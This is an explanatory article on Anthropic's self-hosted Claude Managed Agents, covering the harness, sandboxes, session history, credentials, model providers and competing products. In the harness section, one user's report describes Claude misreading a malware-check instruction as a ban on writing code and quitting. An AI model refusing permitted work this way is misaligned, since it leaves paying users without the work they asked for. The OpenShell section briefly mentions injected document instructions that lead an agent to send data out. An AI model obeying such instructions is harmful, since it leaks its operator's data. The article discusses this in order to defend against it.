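# Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents: Anthropic's November 2026 private beta

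## What an agent service consists of

Claude Managed Agents is a service for running AI agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched it in April 2026 and at first ran all of it. On 12 November 2026 the company opened a private beta of a version that customers run in their own cloud accounts or on their own hardware. Customers request access through their Anthropic account team. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) lists what the customer then hosts: the software that runs the agent, the isolated machines where the agent's code executes, the credentials and the record of each run. The list does not include the Claude model, which the agent needs in order to work. Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* points out that Claude still runs outside the customer's network.

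An agent here is an AI model that works in a loop, using tools and choosing its next step based on the results. Anthropic intends these agents to repair failed software builds, test releases, sort alerts and work through lists of bugs without a person watching each step.

### The parts around the model

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. Developers reach Claude through the Messages API, which returns one reply to each request. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) notes that this basic exchange has stayed the same since 2023, and that the developer's own program has to work out what to do after each reply. The model cannot open a file or run a command itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model can return a structured request that names a tool and gives the arguments, and other software has to carry it out.

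That other software is the harness. Its core is a `while` loop that repeatedly calls the model, passes on its tool requests and returns the results. Most of the work is outside the loop: keeping a process alive through a task of several hours, resuming after an interruption, giving the agent a workspace, and fitting a long task into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. An agent service comes with this work already done.

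Tools are the operations that the harness offers to the model. The model receives a schema for each tool, which formally describes the inputs the tool accepts, and later the result, but never the code behind the tool. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* lists the built-in tools: a shell for typed commands, functions to read, write, edit and search files, a web search, and a function to fetch web pages. Customers can add their own tools.

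Many of the tools a company wants are systems it already has, such as a database or a ticket tracker. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting them to AI applications. The owner of the data sets up an MCP server for it, and applications that follow the standard can connect as clients. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents this arrangement as a replacement for separate connectors for each data source. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares the standard to USB-C.

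An agent runs shell commands and edits files in a sandbox, which is an isolated machine. The sandbox is either a container, which separates a set of programs and files from the rest of a computer, or a virtual machine, which simulates a whole computer. Each run of an agent gets its own sandbox to limit what faulty code can damage. If the customer supplies the sandbox, the customer also runs a process called the worker, which executes the agent's shell and file tools.

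An agent's environment is the configuration of the sandbox where it works, including which software packages the sandbox starts with and which network hosts the agent may reach. An allowlist names the permitted hosts and blocks all others. In a sample environment for Python programming from Anthropic, the sandbox can reach package registries and code hosts, and a developer must add any other host to the `allowed_hosts` list before the agent can reach it.

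A session is one run of an agent on a task. (Anthropic also uses "agent" more narrowly for the saved configuration of model, instructions and tools from which a customer can start many sessions.) The session history records every event in the run. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* defines it as an append-only log, meaning that the software adds entries but never rewrites earlier ones. The history is separate from the context window. When a conversation outgrows the window, the harness can replace older messages with a summary, a step called compaction, while the full entries stay in the history for later use. If a harness process crashes, a new one can read the history and resume the session.

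When Claude reasons at length before answering, the history records an `agent.thinking` entry. According to Anthropic's *Reference*, this entry signals progress but does not contain the reasoning. Someone auditing an agent can therefore see what it did and what results came back, but can see its reasons only where Claude wrote them in its messages.

Finally, credentials are the keys, tokens and passwords that give the agent access to a company's systems. Managed Agents stores them in a separate encrypted vault. When the agent calls an MCP tool, a proxy outside the sandbox fetches the right credential and attaches it to the request. This separation between the sandbox and the credentials dates from the April 2026 design.

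### One turn of the loop

A turn is one round trip between the model and its tools. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes an agent fixing the failing tests in `auth.ts` over four turns. The example uses the Agent SDK, a package that lets developers run the loop inside their own programs, but Managed Agents follows the same cycle. The table shows the first turn alongside the main entries it would add to a Managed Agents session history.

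| Step | What happens | Entry in the session history |
|---|---|---|
| Model request | The harness sends Claude the task, the standing instructions and the tool schemas | `span.model_request_start` |
| Tool request | Claude returns a request to run the command `npm test` | `span.model_request_end`, `agent.tool_use` |
| Execution | The sandbox runs the command, and three tests fail | no entry of its own |
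| Result | The output of the tests goes back to the harness | `agent.tool_result` |
| Next model request | The harness sends the conversation again, with the test output added | `span.model_request_start` |

On the second turn, Claude requests the contents of `auth.ts` and its test file. On the third, it requests an edit and another test run, and all three tests pass. The fourth reply is a short text report to the user. The loop ends because the reply contains no tool request. A bigger job, such as restructuring a login module and updating its tests, can take dozens of tool calls.

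The repetition in the last row matters to anyone who hosts an agent because each new model request contains the original messages, Claude's replies and the tool results so far, unless the harness has shortened them. By the fourth request of this small job, the text sent to the model includes two source files, an edit and the output of two test runs. KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026), a German trade site's report on the November release, makes the same point about model calls from a self-hosted installation. Even if a source file never leaves the customer's disk, its contents still go to the model as text once the agent reads it, though a file stays out of the conversation if no tool returns its contents.

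The loop can also stop before the task is finished, since Claude may refuse or a reply may hit its length limit. In Managed Agents, a user can interrupt a session or send new instructions while it runs, and a permission policy can hold a tool call until a person approves it. In the Agent SDK, at least, turns and spending have no cap unless the developer sets one.

### Where the model requests go

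The model provider is the service that runs Claude and answers model requests. For self-hosted Managed Agents, it can be Anthropic or a cloud company, through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry. The customer can also run a gateway, which relays requests to a provider. The customer can check requests as they pass through the gateway, but the provider still runs the model.

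When a customer uses Claude through a cloud provider, the data processor, the party that handles data on the customer's behalf, may be either that provider or Anthropic. Amazon is the processor on Bedrock, and Anthropic is the processor for Claude in Microsoft Foundry, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Google's cloud offers Claude under both arrangements.

Zero data retention (ZDR) is an agreement under which Anthropic does not keep the content of covered requests and responses after answering. Anthropic still receives the content and processes it with the model. The agreement has exceptions, including content that Anthropic's automated safety systems flag.

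### Three questions in one word

Vonk (2026), in *Self-hosted Managed Agents*, argues that "self-hosting" means something only once one knows what the customer is hosting. For an agent service the word runs together three questions about location:

- Where does the agent's code execute?
- Where does the loop run, and where does its history stay?
- Where does the model run?

The answers can differ from one another, and the following sections trace who controls each of these places. KIberblick sorts Anthropic's arrangements in much the same way:

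| Arrangement | Agent's code executes with | Loop and history are with | Model runs with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service (April 2026) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Self-hosted sandboxes (May 2026) | the customer | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Self-hosted Managed Agents (November 2026) | the customer | the customer | Anthropic or a cloud company |

This simplifies the first two arrangements slightly, because Anthropic also offers Managed Agents through Amazon's and Google's clouds. The main pattern still holds, and the test run from the `auth.ts` job illustrates it.

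With the hosted service, `npm test` runs in a container at Anthropic, and the output goes into a history that Anthropic keeps. With self-hosted sandboxes, the command runs on the customer's machine, but the worker then posts the output to Anthropic, where the loop runs and Claude receives it (Anthropic, *Self-hosted sandboxes*). A company that chose this arrangement to keep its code in-house would still have a transcript at Anthropic that quotes from its files. With self-hosted Managed Agents, the output goes to the Managed Agents server, the program that the customer runs in place of Anthropic's hosted service, and then into the customer's own database. The output still reaches the model provider, because the harness includes it in the next model request.

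A customer who hosts the sandbox controls where the agent's shell commands and file edits run, but not where every tool runs. An MCP tool runs wherever its server is, which may be another company's data centre. A developer who uses the Messages API directly can also have Anthropic's servers run web searches and fetch pages.

Before November 2026, a company that wrote its own harness could already run the tools and loop on its own machines and send out only the model requests. Anthropic acknowledges that teams that wanted the whole service in their own environment had to build the platform themselves. Self-hosted Managed Agents gives these teams Anthropic's harness, with the same core API as the hosted service, but they still have to run the harness themselves.

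## April 2026: Anthropic hosts the whole service

Anthropic launched Claude Managed Agents on 8 April 2026 as a public beta, open to every account on its API. Customers described an agent's task, tools and limits, and Anthropic ran everything else. The launch post, *Claude Managed Agents*, lists sandboxes, sessions that could run for hours and survive a lost connection, scoped permissions, and a trace of each tool call in the Claude Console, the company's web interface for developers. Two features were available only on request, as a research preview. One let an agent start and direct other agents. The other, called outcomes, let a customer define a successful result, and Claude checked and revised its work until the result met that definition.

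Anthropic charged its usual rates for tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, plus $0.08 for each hour that a session was actively running. In its launch post, Anthropic said that teams build agents ten times faster with the service, but it supported this only with customer testimonials, such as Rakuten's report that it deployed each of its specialist agents within a week.

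### The test result

The post's only figure for the quality of the agents' work comes from internal tests on generating structured files. The success rate was as much as 10 points higher with Managed Agents than with a standard loop of prompts, and difficult tasks improved the most. This figure may not measure the whole service. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Managed Agents to speed up AI agent development* (2026), published on launch day, tied the gain to the preview feature that refines Claude's responses. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), published in May, also credits it to outcomes.

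That post explains how outcomes works. The customer writes a rubric listing what a good result must contain. A separate grader compares the output with the rubric in its own context window, so that the agent's reasoning does not sway the grade. The grader identifies anything that falls short, and the agent tries again. Anthropic reports that task success rose 8.4% on Word files and 10.1% on PowerPoint files.

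Most customers could not yet use the feature behind the reported gain in April. Neither post gives the model, the number of tasks or the way Anthropic judged success. The posts also don't specify whether the standard loop got as many attempts as the agent with a grader, so some of the gain may come from trying again. The result is modest evidence that grading and revising improves office files. It is little help in judging whether Anthropic's hosted harness beats a company's own, since a company can add a grader to its own loop too.

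### Everything in one container

Both self-hosted versions build on the architecture of the April service. Lance Martin, Gabe Cemaj and Michael Cohen explain that architecture in *Scaling Managed Agents*, the engineering post Anthropic published alongside the launch.

Anthropic's engineers first put the harness, the session and the sandbox into a single container. This was simple because Claude could edit local files directly and the engineers did not have to design connections between separate services. It also suited earlier models, which could not reliably choose between several places to work.

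Each of these containers held its session, so if a container failed, the session was lost. Containers that stopped responding were also hard to repair. Engineers could see only the container's outgoing stream of events, in which a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a crashed container all looked the same. To find the cause, someone had to open a shell inside the container, but the container often held user data too, so in practice the team could not debug it.

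Anthropic had also designed the harness on the assumption that whatever Claude worked on was in the same container as the harness. Some customers wanted Claude to use systems in their virtual private cloud, a closed-off network within a cloud company's data centres. They had to connect that network directly to Anthropic's or run Anthropic's harness in their own environment. In the April post, a customer-run harness is thus an awkward workaround for a design flaw, but seven months later Anthropic offered one as a product.

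### The calls between the parts

The engineers separated the three parts and connected them through a small set of calls. They compare the result to an operating system, where the `read()` command works the same way on a 1970s disk and a modern solid-state drive because programs never deal with the hardware directly. Anthropic likewise fixed the form of the calls but can replace the software behind them.

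| Call | What it does |
|---|---|
| `provision({resources})` | Sets up a sandbox from a standard recipe |
| `execute(name, input) → string` | Runs a tool and returns the result as text |
| `emitEvent(id, event)` | Adds an event to the session history |
| `getEvents()` | Fetches a chosen stretch of the history |
| `wake(sessionId)` | Starts a new harness for an existing session |
| `getSession(id)` | Retrieves the event log for that harness |

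In the `auth.ts` job from the previous section, the harness reads the pending events and sends the task to Claude. Claude returns a request to run `npm test`, which the harness records with `emitEvent`. If the session has no sandbox yet, `provision` sets one up with a copy of the customer's code. The harness then calls `execute` with the name of the shell tool and the command, and receives a string that reports three failed tests. It records the string and includes it in the next model request.

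The harness can also use the same `execute` call for custom tools and MCP servers. It needs no information about the machine at the other end, which could be a container, a phone or, in the post's example, a Pokémon emulator. Self-hosting depends on this because the call works the same way whoever owns the machine.

If the sandbox fails during the test run, the harness catches the failure as a tool error and passes it to Claude like any other result. If Claude chooses to retry, `provision` sets up a replacement. The post does not explain what happens to edits that existed only in the failed sandbox. In June, Anthropic wrote that the service saves a container's state when its session goes idle, but that alone would not protect edits made since the last save.

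If the harness fails instead, `wake` starts a new one, `getSession` retrieves the log, and the work resumes from the last recorded event. This recovery depends on the log being complete. The post doesn't cover what happens if the harness crashes after a command has run but before recording the result. The log then contains the request but no result, so it doesn't show whether the command took effect. Running the tests again does no harm, but sending a customer the same email twice might.

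The full history also makes compaction less risky. It is hard to know in advance which details a later turn will need, but the harness can use `getEvents` to go back to the events just before a given moment and recover what a summary left out. The engineers could not predict what future models would need, so they left every decision about what to show Claude to the harness and required only that the history be durable and readable.

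### A shorter wait for the first token

The separation also shortened the time to first token, which is the wait between a session accepting work and the model producing the first piece of its response. In the single-container design, Claude could not start until the container was ready. Every session had to copy the code repository, start a process and fetch pending events, even if the agent would never open a file. With the harness outside the container, Claude can start as soon as the service has read the pending events from the history. The service sets up a sandbox only if the session needs one.

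Anthropic reports that the median wait fell by roughly 60% and the 95th-percentile wait, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by over 90%. The post gives no times in seconds. The larger drop at the slow end makes sense if slow container starts had caused the longest waits.

These figures measure how quickly a response starts, not how long a task takes. An agent that needs a sandbox still has to wait for it later in the task. By June, Anthropic was describing a sandbox that starts up while Claude is reasoning, which shortens that wait.

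### Harness assumptions that go stale

The engineers had another reason to keep the harness replaceable. A harness contains assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and a better model can make them wrong. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". To counter this, the engineers added context resets, in which the harness cleared the window and started a fresh agent with a note on the state of the work and the next steps. When they ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the problem was gone and the resets were "dead weight".

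According to a separate post by an Anthropic engineer on harnesses for long-running applications, compaction alone was not enough with Sonnet 4.5, because an agent that continues from a summary can still rush to finish. Resets worked, but they made each run slower and more complex, and used more tokens. The engineer describes the newer model a little more cautiously, writing that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour.

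The same engineer later tried to simplify a harness that used one agent to plan, another to build and a third to evaluate. Cutting it drastically made the results worse and left it unclear which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. With Opus 4.6, the builder no longer needed the harness to divide its work into short stages. The engineer kept the planner because the builder produced applications with fewer features without it. The evaluator was worth using only on tasks near the limit of what the model could do by itself. A better model therefore makes only some parts of a harness unnecessary, and finding them takes testing.

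Keeping the wrong parts of a harness can hurt the model's performance as well as waste time and tokens. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) questions the common assumption that every tool result must pass through the model's context window. Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a benchmark of finding information on the web, rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when the harness let it write code to filter its own tool results.

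The post also describes how one harness feature, compaction, became more useful with newer models. On the same benchmark, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. The newer models are stronger in general, so compaction does not explain the whole difference. But a team that had dropped compaction after testing it on Sonnet 4.5 would have had good reason to test it again.

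Anyone who runs a copy of the harness takes on this problem. On the hosted service, Anthropic can remove a workaround once its models no longer need it, but a copy stays the same until its owner installs a new version. A company that moves to a newer Claude model without updating the harness may keep running workarounds that do nothing or that hold the new model back. If it updates the harness but stays with an older model, it could lose a workaround which that model still needs. It seems safest to treat the model and the harness as a pair, and to rerun the company's own tests when either one changes.

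Customers of the hosted service cannot remove a bad instruction from the harness. In the spring 2026 Hacker News thread *Regression*, a developer complained that Managed Agents attached an instruction to check for malware to every file the agent read. By this account, Claude spent tokens on the check, found no malware, then took the instruction to mean it must not write code, and quit. The developer had to pay for those sessions. This is one user's report, but it describes a fault that a customer with an editable harness could have fixed directly.

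### The objection: dependence on one vendor

At launch, the service ran only on Anthropic's infrastructure. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches managed infrastructure for autonomous AI agents* noted that the announcement did not mention Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, and called this a possible limitation for companies that use several clouds. VentureBeat was more concerned that Anthropic kept session data in a database it managed, which made customers more likely to become locked in.

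Chase (2026) took the argument further in *Your harness, your memory*. Companies can change models fairly easily as long as the model's API stores nothing between requests. Changing gets harder once an agent learns from earlier sessions, because the harness determines what the agent remembers and how that memory reaches the model. If both the harness and the memory sit behind one vendor's API, Chase argues, the customer owns neither. Chase saw the value of this memory after accidentally losing an email assistant. A replacement built from the same template was much worse and had to relearn every preference. Chase's company, LangChain, offers a competing open-source harness, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

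Alderson, a developer writing in May, reached a similar conclusion by comparing managed agents with AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs customers' code so that they don't have to manage servers. Alderson had seen organisations spend months moving off Lambda. Alderson acknowledged that hosted agents can work around the clock and that the vendor handles security updates, but still advised companies to host agents themselves until the market settles.

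Customers can fetch all of Managed Agents' session history, according to Anthropic's documentation, so Chase overstates the case on this point. But that history is a record of events and doesn't include the harness's rules for turning the record into context for the model. Another company's harness would have to supply its own rules. Weilun Chen, a start-up founder quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Managed Agents to Simplify AI Agent Deployment*, wanted Anthropic to propose an open standard for the format of these records.

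Anthropic's case for hosting follows from its argument about stale assumptions. In the June article, Gagan Bhat and Isabella He of Anthropic wrote that for most organisations, maintaining a harness is overhead that does not distinguish their product. If Anthropic updates the harness along with the model, a customer can select the new model, rerun its tests and release the improvement.

Katelyn Lesse and Angela Jiang, the heads of Anthropic's developer platform, answered the question about a "walled garden" in a Sequoia Capital interview, *Anthropic’s Katelyn Lesse & Angela Jiang*. Lesse said the company was not "precious" about whose infrastructure customers used and cared more about how the parts of an agent fit together. Jiang understood why some companies want to own their harness, especially in law and finance, where how the harness checks the model's work can determine whether a product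 is good enough. But both favour tuning a harness to one family of models over switching between models from different companies.

Anthropic could therefore meet The Decoder's objection without giving up much, and it has since made the service available through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Chase's objection is harder to meet, because Anthropic's harness is still built for Claude when it runs on a customer's own machines.

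## May to October 2026: customers host the sandbox

On 19 May 2026 Anthropic released two additions to Claude Managed Agents. Self-hosted sandboxes, in public beta, let an agent's tools run on machines the customer controls. They rely on the separation of harness and sandbox, which dates from April. MCP tunnels, a research preview that customers had to request, let an agent use MCP servers inside a private network.

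Customers could supply their own machines or rent sandboxes from Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal or Vercel. Daytona's sandboxes can pause and resume with their full state. Modal offers GPUs on demand, and Vercel's firewall adds credentials to outgoing requests so that the credentials never enter the sandbox. Customers had other reasons to move besides secrecy. Clay, whose agent Sculptor builds and tests sales and marketing workflows, wanted to attach its own file stores and install packages during a session. Customers also choose the processor and memory, which matters for long software builds.

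### How work reaches the customer's machine

Anthropic's harness cannot directly call a machine behind a company's firewall, so the customer's worker has to collect work from the environment, which acts as a queue on Anthropic's side. According to Anthropic's June documentation, the worker claims a session, downloads the agent's skills (files that give it expertise in a particular field), runs each tool call and posts the result back.

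A worker can poll the queue continuously, which needs only outgoing HTTPS connections, or it can wait for a webhook, a message that Anthropic sends to a web address the customer chooses. The webhook avoids paying for an idle process, but Anthropic must be able to reach the address.

If no worker is connected, the session waits in the queue instead of failing. This helps during a short outage, but a dead worker also produces no error in the session, so the customer has to watch the queue. Anthropic's API reports how many sessions are waiting and how many workers have polled in the last 30 seconds.

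### One tool call through Cloudflare

Cloudflare's integration uses the webhook. The company publishes an open-source template that customers copy into their own Cloudflare accounts, and Cloudflare's *Run Claude Managed Agents in a sandbox* describes what it does. Together with the steps that Anthropic documents for all workers, this is enough to follow the `npm test` command from the `auth.ts` job:

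1. **Notification.** When the session starts, Anthropic puts it in the queue and sends a webhook to a control program in the customer's Cloudflare account. In Anthropic's sample code, the receiving program checks the message's signature before it acts.
2. **Start of the sandbox.** The control program gives the session its own sandbox and applies a policy to its outgoing traffic. The customer's software also has to put the code there, because Anthropic does not mount repositories in self-hosted sandboxes. The session's metadata can identify the right version, for example by a commit hash.
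3. **Request.** At Anthropic, Claude asks to run `npm test`, and the request goes to the customer's side.
4. **Execution.** The command runs in the sandbox. If a test contacts another host, the traffic passes through a proxy that the customer configures. The proxy can block the host or add a credential that the agent never sees.
5. **Result.** The output, with its three failed tests, goes back to Anthropic's harness, and the loop continues there.

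Cloudflare's webhooks mark the start and end of a session, so later tool calls can reuse the same sandbox. The control program saves the sandbox's state while the session sleeps and shuts the sandbox down when the session ends.

Customers choose between two kinds of sandbox, and this job needs the Linux one because `npm test` is a shell command. Cloudflare's lighter alternative, the Dynamic Worker, starts in milliseconds and costs less, but it has no Linux shell. It would suit an agent that only runs short pieces of code, such as a script that reformats data.

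### MCP tunnels

The harness calls MCP servers from Anthropic's side without going through the sandbox, so moving the sandbox into a company's network does not give the agent access to the MCP servers there. Before the tunnels, a company that wanted the agent to use an internal ticket tracker would have had to expose the tracker to the internet or write its own connection.

Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* describes two programs that the customer runs. `cloudflared`, an open-source connector from Cloudflare, opens a connection from inside the network to Cloudflare's servers and keeps it open. A proxy from Anthropic then receives the requests and routes each one to the right MCP server.

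The tunnel needs only an outgoing connection through the firewall, so the company does not have to open a port to the outside. But Anthropic's *Architecture and components* explains that "outbound-only" describes only the connection. Once it is open, Anthropic sends requests through it into the customer's network, so a security team should treat the tunnel as a way in. The proxy limits the addresses that requests can reach, but the tunnel does not log in to the MCP servers, so each server needs its own access control.

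The May announcement describes the traffic between the customer's proxy and Anthropic's backend as encrypted end to end. Cloudflare, which carries the traffic, cannot read it but sees the connecting machine's IP address and the timing and volume of the data. Anthropic can read both requests and responses, which is necessary for Claude to use them.

Tunnels and self-hosted sandboxes work independently. An agent in one of Anthropic's sandboxes can reach a private database through a tunnel, and an agent in a self-hosted sandbox can use public MCP servers. A customer with a worker can avoid the tunnel by having the worker offer the MCP server's functions as custom tools. That may be safer for important work, since Anthropic makes no uptime commitment for tunnels and may discontinue them at any time.

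### Red Hat's test with OpenShell

A customer that hosts the sandbox also has to secure it. According to Anthropic's *Security model*, Anthropic does not inspect the software image the sandbox starts from and cannot isolate tools from one another inside the sandbox. If the customer sets no limits on outgoing traffic, a compromised tool can contact any host.

Red Hat tried to fill this gap with OpenShell, an open-source program started by NVIDIA for isolating AI agents. Red Hat helps maintain OpenShell and plans to build it into its own AI platform, so it has an interest in the result. Anthropic's documentation includes a script that starts a fresh container for each session, and Red Hat's engineers replaced that container with an OpenShell sandbox. The combination worked on a laptop and on a cluster running OpenShift, Red Hat's container platform, without changes to Anthropic's worker model.

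OpenShell blocks all outgoing connections until the customer permits them, and the customer can limit a permission to a single program. It recognises a program by its hash, a fingerprint computed from the program's file. A rule can let the agent's own software reach `api.github.com` but block `curl`, a common tool for transferring data. A list of permitted hosts would treat the two programs alike. This helps if hidden instructions in a document trick the agent into starting another program to send data out, but less if the permitted program can itself send the data to a permitted host.

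The test shows that a customer can add much stricter isolation without rewriting the worker. The post reports no attempted attacks, so readers can't judge from it how well that isolation holds. It also gives no speed figures, and Red Hat calls the work "early validations".

Red Hat's statement that secrets are never stored inside the sandbox also needs a qualification, because in Red Hat's setup the worker runs there and receives the environment key. A worker uses this key to collect sessions from the queue and submit results. Anthropic warns customers to keep their more powerful API key off the worker's machine because the agent's tools could read it there. The same reasoning applies to the environment key unless the sandbox hides it from those tools. One environment key can cover many users' sessions, so Anthropic advises customers who run untrusted code to create separate environments,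 each with its own key. Its current documentation also describes a single-session secret that the worker can use instead of the shared key.

### What stayed with Anthropic

Anthropic continued to run the loop and keep the session history, as Daytona tells its customers. The Decoder's *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* concluded in May that companies could not deploy the agents fully on-premise. The agent would stop if Anthropic's service failed, even if the customer's machines were working.

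Anthropic also handled most credentials, as Help Net Security noted in comparing this arrangement with the November release. MCP credentials were kept in Anthropic's vault. The customer managed the environment key and any credentials that its own proxy added to traffic from the sandbox.

Agents' skills and stored memories also stayed at Anthropic. In June, self-hosted sandboxes did not support memory. According to the current documentation, the worker downloads a copy of the memories for the session and sends changes back. If the worker crashes before it cleans up, the copy stays on the customer's disk until the customer deletes it.

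### Whether files leave the customer

In the May announcement, Anthropic wrote that "files and repositories don't leave" the customer's perimeter. In the June documentation, it made a similar promise about the agent's code and filesystem, then added in the next paragraph that tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic.

The promise is accurate in that Anthropic does not copy the repository, but it is misleading about file contents, because the text of any file the agent reads enters the session history at Anthropic. Code that Claude writes is part of the tool request, so Anthropic receives it before it is written to the customer's disk.

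How much data leaves the sandbox depends on the tools. A search can return a few matching lines, while a read returns a whole file. A custom tool could query a customer database and return only a count. In Red Hat's example, an agent processes personal records and "only the sanitized results" go back to Anthropic, but Red Hat's post describes no step that removes personal data from the results. Someone has to build that step, and it achieves little if the agent can also print the records with a shell command. Keeping sensitive files out of the sandbox protects them more reliably, and Anthropic advises customers to mount only the directories that the tools need.

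The word "perimeter" is also a loose description when Modal or Daytona hosts the sandbox. The customer controls the account and its settings, but the files are on another company's computers.

Anthropic keeps transcripts of the work until the customer deletes them, and its current documentation excludes self-hosted sandboxes from zero data retention. The customer's worker may also keep its own logs of the same content, which Anthropic cannot delete. A company that has to erase someone's data would need to check both places.

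The May release was an improvement for a company that requires its repositories to stay on its own machines, provided the company did not rent the sandbox. The release still could not satisfy a rule that no source code may reach an outside company.

### Other self-hosted coding agents

Several products for writing software offered a similar split at around the same time. The table shows which parts the customer ran.

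| Product | Customer ran | Vendor ran |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, self-hosted environments | Runners, the Claude Code process, copies of repositories, git access | Queue, user interface, stored transcript and, by default, the model |
| Cursor, self-hosted machines | Workers, copies of repositories, commands and file edits | Agent loop, model access, user interface |
| Warp, self-hosted agents | Workers or single runs, copies of repositories, secrets used during a run | Orchestration, session management, routing of model requests |
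| OpenHands Agent Canvas | User interface, agent server, conversation history, stored secrets | None of these parts; the customer supplied a key for a model |

Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, released its version two months before Anthropic's. In *Run cloud agents in your own infrastructure*, Bazzi (2026) promised that the codebase would "never leave your environment" but also explained that results flow back to Cursor. Pertschuk was more exact in *Run cloud agents on machines you manage*, acknowledging that tool outputs may contain code and that Cursor may store transcripts. Cursor's documentation says the product is still not on-premise.

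Warp, which sells a terminal program and cloud agents, explains most clearly what stays on the customer's infrastructure and what doesn't. Warp's *Self-hosting overview* recommends self-hosting to companies that must keep repositories and execution on their own infrastructure. It advises companies that cannot let any code pass through Warp or an outside model provider to talk to Warp before deploying. Warp can start the agents, or customers can start them from their own systems, but session data and model requests go through Warp either way.

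Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, moved more of the work to the customer's machine than self-hosted sandboxes did. A runner there starts the whole Claude Code process, which makes its own requests to the model, so the loop runs there too. The transcript still goes to Anthropic so that developers can continue a session from another device. Even when customers send the model requests to Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, Anthropic says it receives the conversation through the session's event stream. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* notes that tool results can include code. It also recommends the hosted version to most enterprises, since self-hosting requires engineers to maintain it.

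OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, went furthest by letting a company run Agent Canvas, its shared workspace for agents, on the company's own cluster and keep the conversation history there. But OpenHands warns that this version has no built-in login and that all agents share the same machine and storage. The agents' shell can read the disk that holds the conversation history and the encrypted secrets. Anthropic's engineers had abandoned this kind of arrangement by April. OpenHands also sells an enterprise version with user logins and a separate container for each run. A company could therefore keep the agent loop and history in-house without writing everything itself, though the basic version suited only a small group of people who trusted one another.

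### Why Anthropic went further

In November, Anthropic said it was letting customers host the rest of the service because agents had become more capable since May and were taking on more critical work. The agents ran unattended on customers' code and needed access to internal systems, and some teams did not want to give them that much access unless the whole service ran in their own environment. The May arrangement suits such work less well as an agent reads more files, and an agent working overnight on a list of bugs may read hundreds.

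## 12 November 2026: the self-hosted release and its components

Self-hosted Managed Agents opened as a private beta on 12 November. Unlike the hosted service, it isn't open to every API account. KIberblick points out that a company without an Anthropic account team can't join for now.

Customers can now run the "agent control plane", Anthropic's name for the software that starts agents, directs their work and records it. KIberblick and Vonk read the technical documentation the day after the release. Vonk had not run the beta and KIberblick does not mention trying it, so their accounts cover how Anthropic describes the software, not how well it works.

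### The server, the database and the workers

An installation has three parts. The first is the Managed Agents server, `cma-server`, which runs the agent loop, sends the model requests, and provides the API through which developers create agents and start sessions. To do this, a company's applications now call the server instead of Anthropic's API. According to Vonk, the server connects only to destinations the customer has configured.

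The second part is a database, which must be version 16 or later of the open-source program PostgreSQL. It stores the agents, the sessions and their histories, so a session's history remains after its sandbox shuts down. The server can also start without a database, but Le Monde Informatique's *Anthropic ouvre l'auto-hébergement de Claude Managed Agents* (2026) warns that it then keeps everything in memory and loses it at the next restart. That may be enough for a short trial, but for real work it would bring back the main weakness of Anthropic's original single-container design, because one crash would again destroy the sessions.

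The third part is the workers, which run the agent's shell and file tools as they did in the May arrangement. The self-hosted release has no webhooks to alert them to new jobs, so they probably poll the customer's own server.

In the `auth.ts` job, a developer's program sends the server a request to start a session. The server records the task in the database and sends it to the model provider, and Claude replies with a request to run `npm test`. A worker runs the command, and the server stores the output and adds it to the next model request. The exchange between harness and worker can now stay entirely on the customer's network.

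KIberblick reports that customers need a separate installation for each client or level of trust that they want to keep apart. A software company that runs agents for ten clients would then have ten installations to maintain. A bank would also need separate installations to keep an agent with access to payment systems away from one that anybody in the office can use.

### Packages, sign-in and secrets

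Anthropic supplies the software in two packages, one for Docker Compose and one for Kubernetes. Docker Compose starts a group of containers from a single configuration file, usually on one machine. Kubernetes runs containers across many machines, and its package is a set of installation templates called Helm charts. A team would normally try the service with Docker Compose and use Kubernetes for heavier work, especially if it already runs Kubernetes.

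Developers who use the hosted service get their API keys from Anthropic's Console. In a self-hosted installation, people can sign in through the company's identity provider, the system that manages employees' accounts. The connection uses OpenID Connect, a standard way for one program to confirm a user's identity to another. A company can therefore manage access to its agents in the same place as access to its other systems, and closing a former employee's account should also stop that person from signing in to the agent service.

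Customers can keep the agents' credentials in their own secrets manager, a program for storing passwords and keys, and Vonk notes that Anthropic holds none of them. The proxy attaches credentials to MCP calls and to calls to some other APIs. The server needs its own access to a model provider, which customers of the hosted service don't have to arrange separately.

### The choice of model provider

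By default, the server sends model requests to Anthropic's own API. The customer can choose Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry instead, or send the requests through its own gateway. A company that already uses Claude through Amazon or Google can run the agents in the same cloud.

The choice has little effect on which models a customer can get. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* show that Claude Fable 5.2, released three days before the beta, was available through all three cloud companies at launch. The same was true of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Optional features differ more. Fable 5.2's fast mode, which produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, launched only on Anthropic's own API. The `inference_geo` setting, which fixes where Anthropic processes a request, also works only there. Customers of the cloud companies choose a region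 from their provider instead.

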